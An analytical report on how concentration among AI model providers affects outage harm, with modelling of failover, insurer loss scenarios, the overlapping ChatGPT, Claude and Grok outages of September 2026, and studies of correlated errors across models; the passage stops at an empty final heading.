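Size explains little of this record. Up to 2024, OpenAI was the larger company and had the lower uptime. In 2026 Anthropic had the lower uptime, and by Menlo Ventures' estimate it also had the largest share of enterprise API spending, although OpenAI was still ahead by other counts. Age is a good explanation for the gap between AI services and Stripe, which has had more than a decade to improve a well-understood product, but it doesn't explain the differences between AI companies, because OpenAI's older API had lower uptime than Anthropic's newer one up to 2024.

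Growth best fits the timing of the failures. Chu and colleagues found that Anthropic's availability declined after April 2024, and suggest new products and a sharp increase in demand as possible causes. At Microsoft, AI incidents rose almost tenfold after the release of GPT-4 brought in many new users. Anthropic's API uptime later rose from 99.17 to 99.46 percent in eleven weeks of 2026, far too quickly for the company's size or age to explain the improvement. New chips or the repair of one troublesome component could explain it.

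This evidence is circumstantial. Incidents at the services that Chu and colleagues studied peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, when demand is high and engineers are also releasing changes. The data cover too few companies to separate the effects of demand and releases statistically. A tenfold rise in incidents may mean fewer incidents per request, if traffic grew more than tenfold, but an agent's owner would still care how many hours the agent is stuck.

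If growth is the main cause, which provider dominates can matter more than how dominant it is. Suppose every agent uses one of the two APIs, in proportion to the shares Menlo Ventures reports, 55 percent for Anthropic and 31 percent for OpenAI. With the September uptime figures, the average agent loses about 7.4 hours to downtime in 90 days. If the two companies swapped shares, the average agent would lose about 4.7 hours, and the HHI would not change.

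### Where small providers are missing

The dispute is about large and small providers, but nearly all of these data come from large companies. Ookla's study includes no small AI provider, and the study by Chu and colleagues includes only one, Character.AI. Monitoring companies cover more providers but find no reported incidents for most of them. For January 2026, IsDown counted 24 incidents at Anthropic, 14 at OpenAI and two at Groq, a company that runs other developers' open models. Cohere, DeepSeek, Google Gemini, Perplexity, Replicate and xAI reported none.

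It is hard to believe that six AI services ran for a month without a fault. IsDown warns in its *LLM Providers Status Report* (2026) that a provider with more incidents may simply report more openly. A small provider that does keep a public log can look reliable. Pingoru's *Cerebras Outage History* (2026) lists 27 incidents in 12 months, typically lasting two hours, for Cerebras, a chip company that also hosts models. Anthropic logged twice as many in February alone, but a company with more models and products has more to log.

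Testing providers from outside avoids the problem of self-reporting. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same tasks to competing hosts of six open models, in three rounds over 43 days. More expensive hosts were faster, but price had no stable relationship with availability (the median correlation was 0.00) or with accuracy. One host's copy of a Llama model did nearly as well as other hosts' copies on general knowledge but failed badly at multi-step reasoning, which uptime figures would not show. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open models in late 2025, points out that a service can also be up and still return wrong error codes or empty error messages, which may leave an agent unable to tell what went wrong.

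Price is a poor proxy for size, so these tests do not show whether small hosts fail more often than large ones. The tests show that a good choice of host can soon go out of date. For each combination of model and task, He and colleagues looked for the cheapest host that was reliable and about as accurate as the best. Within 13 days, the choice had changed for 4 of the 17 combinations they could compare. The causes included usage limits, recoveries from earlier trouble, drops in quality and hosts leaving the market. When a host closes, its status page disappears too, so records built from surviving hosts make small providers look more reliable than they are.

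## Are many small outages better than one large one?

A large provider may be more reliable than small ones, with rarer outages that each stop more agents. If stopping every agent does ten times the harm of stopping a tenth of them, only total downtime matters, and the more reliable provider is the better choice. If stopping every agent does a hundred times the harm, the large provider has to be far more reliable than the small ones to be the better choice.

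### The break-even point

Suppose there are *n* providers of equal size, each down a fraction *p* of the time. If a share *s* of agents is down at once, the harm is *s*ᵃ, so a total outage scores 1. The exponent *a* describes how harm grows with the size of the outage. With *a* = 1, harm is proportional to the share. With *a* = 2, stopping half the agents does a quarter of the harm of stopping them all, so large outages are disproportionately bad. With *a* below 1, each additional agent that stops adds less harm than the one before.

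If outages are rare and independent, two of them seldom overlap. At any moment the chance that one provider is down is about *n* × *p*, and the harm is then (1/*n*)ᵃ. The expected harm is therefore about

*n* × *p* × (1/*n*)ᵃ = *p* / *n*ᵃ⁻¹

A single provider that is down a fraction *q* of the time stops everyone when it fails, so its expected harm is simply *q*. It does less harm than the *n* small ones only if

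*p*/*q* > *n*ᵃ⁻¹

The table shows the result for ten small providers that are each down 1 percent of the time, or 88 hours a year. The third column also includes times when several are down at once, which the simple rule leaves out.

| Exponent *a* | How many times as reliable the single provider must be (simple rule) | The same, exactly | Most it can be down in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 270 hours |
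| 1 | 1 | 1 | 88 hours |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 29 hours |
| 2 | 10 | 9.2 | 9.5 hours |
| 3 | 100 | 78 | 1.1 hours |

"Times as reliable" means *p*/*q*, the ratio of the two downtimes. If harm is proportional, any gain in reliability justifies the single provider. In the top row, the single provider can be down three times as much as the small providers and still cause less harm.

When *a* = 2, the expected harm is the average of the squared share of agents that are down, which equals the square of the average share plus its variance. The share has average *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so the expected harm is exactly 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109. To do no more harm, the single provider must be down no more than 0.109 percent of the time.

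Differences in downtime close to ninefold do occur between providers. In early September 2026, Anthropic's API had about eight times as much downtime as OpenAI's, by the companies' own figures. But both are among the largest providers, and there is no comparable figure for large providers against small ones.

The real market also has several large providers, so each needs a smaller reliability advantage than a single provider would. With unequal shares and rare outages, the expected harm is *p* times the sum of each provider's share raised to the power *a*. For *a* = 2, that is *p* × HHI/10,000. In the example market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, each provider would have to be about 3.8 times as reliable as the ten small ones to match their expected harm by the simple rule, or 3.5 times by the exact formula.

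### When the small providers fail together

Ten companies that rent the same cloud are not really independent. Let *r* be the correlation between the outages of any two of them, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always go down together. For *a* = 2, the expected harm becomes

*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

With *r* = 0.2, whenever one provider is down, any other has about a 21 percent chance of being down too, instead of 1 percent. The expected harm rises to 0.00287, and the single provider now needs to be only about 3.5 times as reliable. At *r* = 0.5, it needs to be 1.8 times as reliable. At *r* = 1, all ten providers fail together, so any improvement on their reliability is enough. The true value of *r* depends on how much infrastructure the providers share.

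The average also doesn't show how severe the worst outages are. With ten independent providers, half or more of all agents would be without service at the same time for less than one second a year. If *r* were 0.2 because some events disable all ten providers at once, and each provider's other outages were independent, all agents would be without service for about 18 hours a year, compared with 25 hours for a single provider at the break-even point.

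The same correlation could also come from more frequent events that each disable a few of the ten. Average harm would be the same for *a* = 2, but for *a* = 3 it would be higher with the events that disable all ten. The measured correlation between pairs of providers is therefore not enough to determine average harm if harm rises very steeply with outage size.

### How steep is the harm curve?

Nobody has measured *a* for AI agents, but there are reasons to expect the curve to bend both ways.

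Harm rises more steeply with the size of an outage when businesses share the same backup. If a shop's refund agent stops and its own staff take over, it makes no difference how many other shops have the same problem. It matters a great deal if every shop calls the same temp agency or outsourced call centre, or sends its traffic to the same rival model. Suppose this shared backup can cover a tenth of all the agents' work. An outage at one of ten equal providers then does almost no harm, while a total outage leaves nine-tenths of the work undone. If each small provider is down 1% of the time, outages are independent, and harm is proportional to the work left undone, a single provider would have to be down only about a twentieth as often as each small one to do no more harm overall.

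Firms can also share a limited pool of repair specialists. When one flaw disables the same software at many firms, they all need those specialists at once, and each firm waits longer than if it were the only one affected. This applies when each customer must repair its own systems. If the fault is in the provider's data centre, the provider's engineers can repair it once for everyone.

Firms also depend on each other. A manufacturer whose own agents are working may still have to stop if its suppliers' agents can't confirm deliveries. This makes harm rise quickly at first, but if losing half the agents has already halted most business, losing the other half adds little. The real curve may therefore be S-shaped, with small outages nearly harmless and the damage from large ones levelling off, in which case no single value of *a* fits the whole curve.

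Other effects make large outages less harmful than their size implies. If one accountant's agents fail on the day tax returns are due, the clients may have to pay penalties, but if half the country's accountants have the same problem, the tax office will probably extend the deadline. A large outage is also easier to recognise than an isolated fault, so people waste less time checking their own systems, and regulators and providers can coordinate their response.

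### Why firms may choose more concentration than is good for everyone

A firm that picks a provider cares about its own downtime, which doesn't depend on how many other firms are down at the same time. Suppose one of the ten providers cuts its downtime from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and every customer of the other nine moves to it. Every customer's downtime is now half what it was. But if *a* = 2 and outages were independent before the move, expected harm to the ecosystem more than quadruples, from 0.00109 to 0.005. If *a* = 1, total harm is the sum of each firm's losses, so halving every firm's downtime also halves the expected harm to the ecosystem.

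Beale and colleagues (2011) describe a similar conflict between banks and their regulator in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money over many assets. But if all banks hold the same mix of assets, the chance that many fail together can rise. A regulator who especially wants to avoid multiple failures would therefore prefer banks to diversify differently from each other, even if this makes some of them less safe individually.

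The comparison with agents is imperfect, because banks in this theory become alike by diversifying, while firms that use agents become alike by choosing the same best supplier. In both cases, though, the danger comes from choices that are sensible for each firm, so better information about reliability would not remove it. Publishing accurate uptime figures might speed up the move to a single provider.

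### Agents that work in a chain

So far each task has needed only one provider, but many tasks pass through several agents. One might read a customer's complaint, a second look up the order, a third check the refund policy, a fourth approve the payment and a fifth write the reply. If each agent runs on a different provider, and each provider works 99 percent of the time independently of the others, the task succeeds only 0.99⁵ = 95.1 percent of the time. If all five share one provider, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. Sharing a provider therefore makes this task more likely to succeed, even if that provider is no more reliable than the others.

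This doesn't mean that the whole ecosystem should share one provider, because different tasks can use different providers even if each task uses only one. The table compares three arrangements in which each provider is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Harm is calculated with *a* = 2 and shown as a percentage of the harm from a permanent total outage.

| Arrangement | Tasks lost on average | Expected harm |
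|---|---|---|
| Ten providers, each task uses only one of them | 1% | 0.11% |
| One provider for everything | 1% | 1% |
| Ten providers, each task uses five picked at random | 4.9% | 2.5% |

Mixing providers within tasks is the worst of the three, even though the market has ten equal companies and an HHI of only 1,000. Half of all tasks need any given provider, so one provider's outage stops half of them. A second simultaneous outage raises the share to 78 percent, and a third raises it to 92 percent.

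*Cloud Down* (2018), a study of cloud outages by the insurance market Lloyd's and the risk-modelling company AIR Worldwide, applies the same reasoning to a firm that rents several clouds. Its example is an employee who needs both Microsoft Office and the company network to edit a shared document. Losing either stops the job, so the loss from both failing together is smaller than the sum of the two separate losses. The study therefore assumes that when a firm uses *X* clouds, losing one costs more than 1/*X* of what losing all of them would.

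The best arrangement in the table is hard to achieve when a task crosses company boundaries. A shop can run its own five agents on one provider, but it can't choose the provider behind the bank's agent or the courier's. In a fragmented market, such tasks will usually depend on several providers. The 95.1 percent figure is too low for work that can wait. If the fifth agent can write its reply an hour later, an outage only delays the task.

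### What insurers' scenarios assume

Insurers have been estimating the cost of large cloud outages for years, because one event could bring claims from thousands of customers. Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide modelled 12.4 million US businesses and estimated their losses if a cloud provider went down completely. They ranked the providers by market share but did not name them.

| Provider's rank | Down for half a day to 1 day | Down for 3 to 6 days | Down for 5.5 to 11 days |
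|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $5.9 billion | $14.7 billion | $23.8 billion |
| 3rd | $2.8 billion | $6.9 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 10th | $0.85 billion | $2.1 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 15th | $0.43 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |

Losing the largest provider for three to six days costs about 14 times as much as losing the fifteenth. This ratio can't show whether harm grows faster than the share of businesses affected, because the model calculates each company's loss separately and adds them up, which is equivalent to setting *a* = 1 across companies. For instance, a company's chance of activating a backup plan doesn't depend on how many other companies need one.

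An outage in the second column lasts on average six times as long as one in the first, but costs only 2.5 times as much. Six short outages of the largest provider would therefore cost about $35 billion, while one long outage with the same total downtime would cost $14.7 billion. The main reason is that the model assumes each company takes one to seven days to return to normal after service resumes, so every interruption adds a recovery cost. Backup plans also limit the losses in long outages. The model assumes that 27 percent of companies with under $1 billion in revenue have a plan working on the first day, and that half still have none working after a week. For larger companies the figures are 44 and 20 percent, and a working plan cuts losses by 40 percent on average.

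Users need time to recover after each interruption, which is a disadvantage of small providers if their outages are more frequent. But the assumed recovery times fit a factory that has lost its ordering system for days better than an agent that has lost its model for an hour. Restarting agents still takes some work, since someone may have to check, for example, which half-finished refunds went through.

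Lost revenue is also an imperfect measure of harm to the whole ecosystem. If one online shop is down, its customers can buy from a rival, which gains some of the sales the shop loses. If the rivals are down too, the purchases are delayed or never happen. Adding up each firm's lost sales therefore overstates the harm to society more for small outages than for large ones, which suggests a steeper harm curve than the one in the model.

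Later estimates of the losses from a cloud outage differ about fivefold. Guy Carpenter (2019), a reinsurance broker, analysed 23 possible catastrophes for the US cyber insurance market and found that a long outage at a leading cloud provider would be the costliest, at $14.3 billion. A year earlier, Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide had estimated insured losses of $2.75 billion if the largest provider went down for three to six days, since few businesses had suitable cover. The two analyses may have assumed outages of different lengths, but a gap this large still leaves the likely losses very uncertain.

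A newer scenario covers an outage in a single cloud region, which is closer to how clouds usually fail. Parametrix (2026), an insurer of digital downtime, estimated with the non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre that losing Amazon's Dublin region for 24 hours would cost UK companies £1 billion in revenue, and losing its Northern Virginia region would cost them £650 million. These figures cover only companies that use the affected region directly. The centre's chief executive, Will Mayes, expects actual losses to be significantly higher once the effects on those companies' customers are counted.

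The same analysis shows why the number of firms affected by an outage can be a poor measure of its harm. Only 11 percent of UK companies depend on the cloud for critical functions, according to Computer Weekly, but they account for 64 percent of company revenue. The share of agents that stop could be just as poor a measure if a few large firms run the most important agents.

Real outages have so far cost insurers less than the modelled scenarios. The risk-modelling company CyberCube expected the AWS fault of October 2025 to cause insured losses of $38 million to $581 million, probably towards the lower end, according to Insurance Post's *CyberCube expects AWS outage to have ‘moderate’ insurance impact*. The 2018 study's central estimate for an outage of the largest provider lasting half a day to a day was $1.08 billion. In that scenario every customer is cut off completely, whereas the real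 fault left part of Amazon's cloud working.

The insurance industry hasn't agreed that AI creates a new problem. In April 2026, CyberCube warned that computing, cloud and model providers "could act as shared points of failure" if AI becomes core infrastructure, as Artemis reported. In September, CyberCube (2026) published a framework for classifying AI losses that lists single points of failure among the features AI risk shares with cyber risk. But according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, specialists at Guy Carpenter think AI will make cyber events more frequent and more severe without by itself creating the kind of single point of failure that catastrophe models usually cover.

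Trout and colleagues call for formal AI catastrophe scenarios with loss estimates, including the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years. They warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it triggered a wider slowdown and insurers made it worse by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did with terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That would be a very steep harm curve, but they are describing AI catastrophes in general, and an ordinary outage is unlikely to do $100 billion of damage. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated a global loss of $3.5 trillion in an earlier scenario in which attackers hit a major payment system. That figure covers the whole economy, whereas the cloud scenarios count losses to direct users.

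Harm to insurers also rises steeply when claims arrive together, because their capital is limited. They can pay a thousand claims spread over ten years from each year's premiums, but the same claims in one week could bankrupt them. *A simulation of the insurance industry* shows how dependence on a shared supplier can cause many insurers to fail at once. Its simulated insurers used between one and four different risk models. The number of bankruptcy events hardly changed with the number of models, but events in which a large share of the insurers failed were much more common when they all used the same model.

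According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently limit their exposure to model providers by excluding large outages at those providers from their policies and capping payouts in the tens of millions of dollars. Both measures protect the insurer but leave customers to bear the cost of a large outage.

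## Does having a backup provider protect against a shared outage?

Firms that can't insure against a large outage can still arrange failover, which automatically switches them to a second provider when the first one fails. Failover works well when the fault is inside one provider, but much less well when the fault is in something both providers use, or when too many customers switch to the same provider at once.

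### How failover works

Suppose the shop's refund agent is halfway through a complaint when its usual model stops responding. The agent's software, or the gateway that forwards its requests, has to detect the failure. A refused connection is easy to detect, but a slow response is ambiguous because a model can take minutes to work through a hard problem. With a short time limit, the system abandons requests that would have succeeded, but a longer limit keeps customers waiting.

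Error codes can also be misleading. OpenAI (2026) reports that during a fault on 2 June 2026, its systems wrongly rejected requests from Codex with code 429, which normally means that a customer has sent too many requests. Software that relies on this usual meaning waits and tries again when it should switch to a backup provider.

Next, the software sends the request to the backup model, along with a record of what the agent has already done. Without that record, the backup model may issue the refund a second time. Payment systems can guard against this by giving each refund a unique number and refusing to process the same number twice. The shop may be unable to access files or conversation history that it keeps only on the first provider's servers.

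The backup must also be able to process the request. Providers use different formats for describing tools to a model and for returning the model's tool calls. A gateway can translate the formats, but it can't make two models behave alike. A prompt that the shop has refined for months on one model may cause another to approve refunds too readily or ask needless questions, so the shop has to test its agent on both.

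Providers also cap how many requests and tokens each customer can send per minute. These caps usually rise with spending, so a backup account kept only for emergencies may have limits too low for the customer's full traffic.

Finally, the agent has to return to its usual provider, preferably by sending a few requests first and the rest later. During one outage, OpenAI restored service by undoing a faulty configuration change, but a separate bug in its deployment system led to a second period of errors, so an agent that had returned at the first sign of recovery would have failed again.

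### How much a second provider helps

Suppose for now that switching is instant and always works. Each provider is down a fraction *p* of the time, and a fraction β of that downtime comes from common causes, events that disable both providers. The two are then down together for about this fraction of the time:

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate faults that happen to overlap. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. For two providers, β nearly equals the correlation between outages in the earlier calculations.

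If each provider is down 1 percent of the time and a tenth of that downtime comes from common causes, both are down at once about 0.108 percent of the time: 0.1 percent from common causes and 0.0081 percent from separate failures that overlap. That is roughly ten times the 0.01 percent expected if all failures were independent, but still about a ninth of the downtime with one provider. The table converts this into downtime per year and adds a third provider, assuming that common causes disable all three.

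| Share of downtime from common causes | One provider | Two providers | Three providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 hours | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 88 hours | 1.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 88 hours | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 88 hours | 44 hours | 44 hours |

Once a firm has a backup provider, common causes account for most of the remaining downtime, even if they are only a small share of all outages. When that share is 10 percent, adding a third provider saves only 42 minutes a year. Reliable failover matters much more. If failover fails one time in ten, because of an expired password or a quota that is too low, annual downtime with two providers rises from 9.5 to about 17 hours. A firm in this position would gain more from rehearsing failover than from adding a third provider.

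### Shared clouds and networks

An outage on 18 November 2025 shows how one supplier's failure can cut off competing AI services. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. According to Cloudflare, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection software. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and servers across the network began returning errors. For about three hours, many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although the models themselves had not failed. Switching from one to the other did not help if both connections ran through Cloudflare. A model running on the customer's own machines would have kept answering.

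Customers may not learn about such a dependency until it fails. On 23 July 2026, botched network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the API, according to OpenAI (2026). Service had recovered by 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of junk traffic then caused a second disruption, which lasted until 2:26 p.m. A firm that wants an independent backup has to know which networks and data centres each model company rents, but its contracts may not list them.

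### The morning of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within a few hours of each other on 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Some people also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage when Walker wrote. The timeline below combines Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and a copy of Anthropic's status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

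| Pacific time | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6:23 | Anthropic | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | SpaceXAI | Grok fails on the web, in apps and through the API |
| 6:41 | Anthropic | Engineers report that they have identified the cause |
| 7:43 | OpenAI | A routing error cuts some users off from ChatGPT and Codex |
| 8:17 | OpenAI | Engineers fix the routing error, but another period of errors follows |
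| 8:25 | Anthropic | All affected models except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 have recovered |
| 9:15 | OpenAI | The company marks its incident as resolved |
| 9:16 | Anthropic | The errors end |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI | The company reports that Grok is fixed |

All three companies had trouble at the same time for at least 34 minutes, from 7:43 to 8:17. Their explanations were brief. OpenAI blamed the routing error and later added a write-up to its incident record. Anthropic called its problem an infrastructure issue, and its status updates did not include the cause its engineers had identified. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

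That apology is the best evidence for a shared cause. In May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. Claude and Grok also failed within seven minutes of each other, which would happen only about 1 percent of the time if two unrelated outages started at random times on the same day. Claude's failure was partial, which fits the loss of one data centre among several, since Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But Anthropic has not confirmed the link, and neither it nor OpenAI cited an outside cause when WIRED asked. SpaceXAI did not name the partners it apologised to.

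The Memphis incident doesn't explain ChatGPT's failure, which started more than an hour later. A fault at a big cloud or network company is also unlikely, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok overwhelmed ChatGPT. There is a partial precedent from June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, went down on the same day. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that Perplexity's site was over capacity after a surge in requests. The timing in September also fits a surge, because ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. But OpenAI fixed the routing error while Grok and some Claude models were still failing. If displaced users had been the main cause, ChatGPT should have struggled until they could go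 back. The explanation can't be ruled out, because ChatGPT had a later period of errors, and a surge could also have made a small routing mistake more damaging.

Coincidence is a more plausible explanation for ChatGPT's outage overlapping with Claude's than it first appears. Notebookcheck's uptime figures from that month were 99.64 percent for ChatGPT and 99.4 percent for the Claude app. At those rates, independent outages would overlap for an average of about 2.8 minutes every 90 days. Because outages come in blocks, that could amount to one 34-minute overlap about every three years, or one a year if all outages fell within the same eight hours of the day. Chu and colleagues did find that incidents cluster in Pacific working hours.

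The most likely account is therefore that Claude and Grok shared a cause and ChatGPT failed separately. But Xinhua reported on 4 September that public information had not confirmed a common cause for the three outages. Businesses therefore don't know β in the formula above. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, they cannot assess how likely such an overlap is to recur.

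Ticong (2026) concluded in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models helps little when several services fail at once. This applies to people switching between chat apps, but agents may have had better options. Anthropic and SpaceXAI reported trouble with their APIs, while OpenAI's statements mentioned ChatGPT and Codex. An agent that could switch from Claude to OpenAI's API may well have kept working, while one with Grok as its backup would have been stuck. Anthropic also published what it called an exhaustive list of affected models, so an agent could have switched to a Claude model that wasn't on the list without changing provider or message format.

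### How many users have a working backup?

Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep "hot backups" with different providers, ready to take over at once. They conclude that a failure at one provider would not stop every application built on its models. They cite no survey or usage data for the claim about backups, which is very important to their argument that insurers can eventually cover such failures.

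Many companies pay several model providers, which makes it plausible that a backup would protect them in a shared outage but doesn't confirm it. A company may use Claude for coding and GPT for customer service, with neither set up to replace the other. Even an agent product that lets users choose between providers may require them to switch by hand.

Cursor, a code editor, offers models from several companies, but this didn't keep every agent running when Anthropic's Claude had errors on 3 September. Cursor warned that the errors could make agents fail partway through their work, and its own incident lasted 2 hours and 14 minutes, according to Pingoru (2026). It posted its first notice at 7:17, nearly an hour after Claude's errors began, so a customer who waited for that notice before switching models would have lost that time.

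A useful survey would ask companies what share of their agent traffic can switch to a backup provider without human help, when they last tested the switch, and whether the backup's quota covers the full load. Trout and colleagues themselves warn that the protection could shrink if developers come to rely on a single preferred provider.

### When everyone switches at once

Backups that work when one firm needs them can fail when all firms need them at once. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled how overload spreads through a network. They gave each node a load, equal to the number of shortest paths running through it, and enough capacity for that load plus a fixed margin. When they removed a node, its paths shifted to other nodes. Any node whose load now exceeded its capacity also failed, and the paths shifted again. In networks where a few nodes carried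 very heavy loads, removing the busiest one could start a cascade that destroyed much of the network, while removing a random node rarely did. Networks with evenly spread loads were much more resistant.

This model doesn't exactly fit the star-shaped network of agents and providers, but agents that switch do add their load to the surviving providers. Failover can therefore give the network a tipping point that it lacks when agents don't switch.

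Suppose every provider has 25 percent spare capacity. One provider fails, and 60 percent of its users switch to the remaining providers in proportion to those providers' size. In the market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the largest provider fails, and in the other, one of ten equal providers fails. Loads are percentages of all agents' normal traffic.

| Surviving provider | Normal load | Capacity | Load after the switch |
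|---|---|---|---|
| Provider with 30 percent | 30 | 37.5 | 48 |
| Provider with 20 percent | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Each of the nine equal providers | 10 | 12.5 | 10.7 |

Both survivors in the concentrated market are overloaded, and they would be if any more than a quarter of the failed provider's users switched. None of the nine equal providers is overloaded, even if everyone switches. In general, when a provider with share *s* fails and a fraction *x* of its users switch, the survivors need spare capacity of

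*x* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

If 60 percent of a failed provider's traffic switches to its rivals, they need spare capacity equal to 60 percent of their normal traffic when the failed provider carried half the market, and about 7 percent when it carried a tenth. Anthropic receives 55 percent of enterprise API spending. If it carried the same share of traffic, its rivals would need spare capacity equal to 73 percent of their normal traffic. Providers that wait months for new chips are unlikely to keep that much capacity idle.

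The outcome depends on how the surviving providers handle traffic beyond their spare capacity. If they reject it and keep serving their own customers, they can absorb 12.5 of the 30 points of traffic that arrive, and the ecosystem loses 37.5 percent of its agents instead of the 20 percent it would lose with unlimited spare capacity. If they accept everything and collapse, all agents stop. Quotas are a nuisance for customers in an emergency, but they help providers limit the damage by rejecting excess traffic.

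OpenAI has described a cascade of this kind in its own systems. Maintenance on cloud infrastructure took one regional copy of a database out of service, and the remaining copies could not handle the full workload. Requests slowed or failed, which made the system's caches (stores of recent answers that spare the database work) less effective and increased the load further. In another incident, OpenAI mistakenly sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, disrupting ChatGPT's website for about 40 minutes. Agents can add to such overloads by retrying. If every failed request triggers three more attempts, an overloaded provider may face up to four times its normal demand, so well-designed software waits longer after each failure before trying again.

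Ten equal providers can also overload each other if many of their customers choose the same backup. If 60 percent of one provider's users switch to a single rival, its load rises from 10 to 16, above its capacity of 12.5. If that rival fails too and most of its traffic moves to another single provider, the cascade continues, even though the HHI was only 1,000 before the first failure. Market shares in normal times don't measure this risk, because it depends on which backup each customer has chosen.

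Customers can reduce the risk by choosing different backups from one another, delaying work that isn't urgent, or paying for reserved capacity. Reserved capacity is the most dependable option, but it means paying for chips that sit idle most of the year. A firm that chooses a backup without reserving capacity pays much less, but it may not learn until a large outage that thousands of others rely on the same backup.

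## Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Any other working model can take over when a provider goes down, but a second provider helps with a wrong answer only if its model gets that question right. If every company's model misreads a certain kind of customer email in the same way, a shop that checks one model against another will miss the mistake. Agents will then mishandle that email as uniformly in a market of ten providers as under a monopoly.

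Models have correlated errors if they are wrong on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 200 × 200 / 1,000 = 40 questions. If they also pick at random among the three wrong options, they should give the same wrong answer on about 13 of those 40. The table compares these counts with those for an invented pair of models whose errors are correlated.

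| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both models get wrong | 40 | 104 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 33% | 60% |
| Questions with the same wrong answer | 13 | 62 |
| First model's errors that a comparison reveals | 187 of 200 | 138 of 200 |

If both models have error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of questions that both get wrong is

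*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The last column of the table uses *r* = 0.4. At that value, a shop that has a person check every disagreement between the two models would miss 62 of the first model's errors, nearly five times as many as if the errors were independent.

### How often models share mistakes

The 60 percent in the table comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

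One pair of models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer using one to check the other would have had almost no protection against errors.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Law students might well pick many of the same options.

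In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong for about 29 of them.

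A standard formula converts the average correlation *r* into the number of independent models that would carry as much information as *n* correlated ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent models. The same measure was 5.8 for the human annotators. Adding models barely helps, since at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings.

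Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often on one leaderboard, Helm, and 7 points on the other. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that the errors of a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba were more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

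Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. That share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs. A team choosing a second model to check its first would therefore do better to test pairs on its own work than to choose by company.

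### Are better models more alike?

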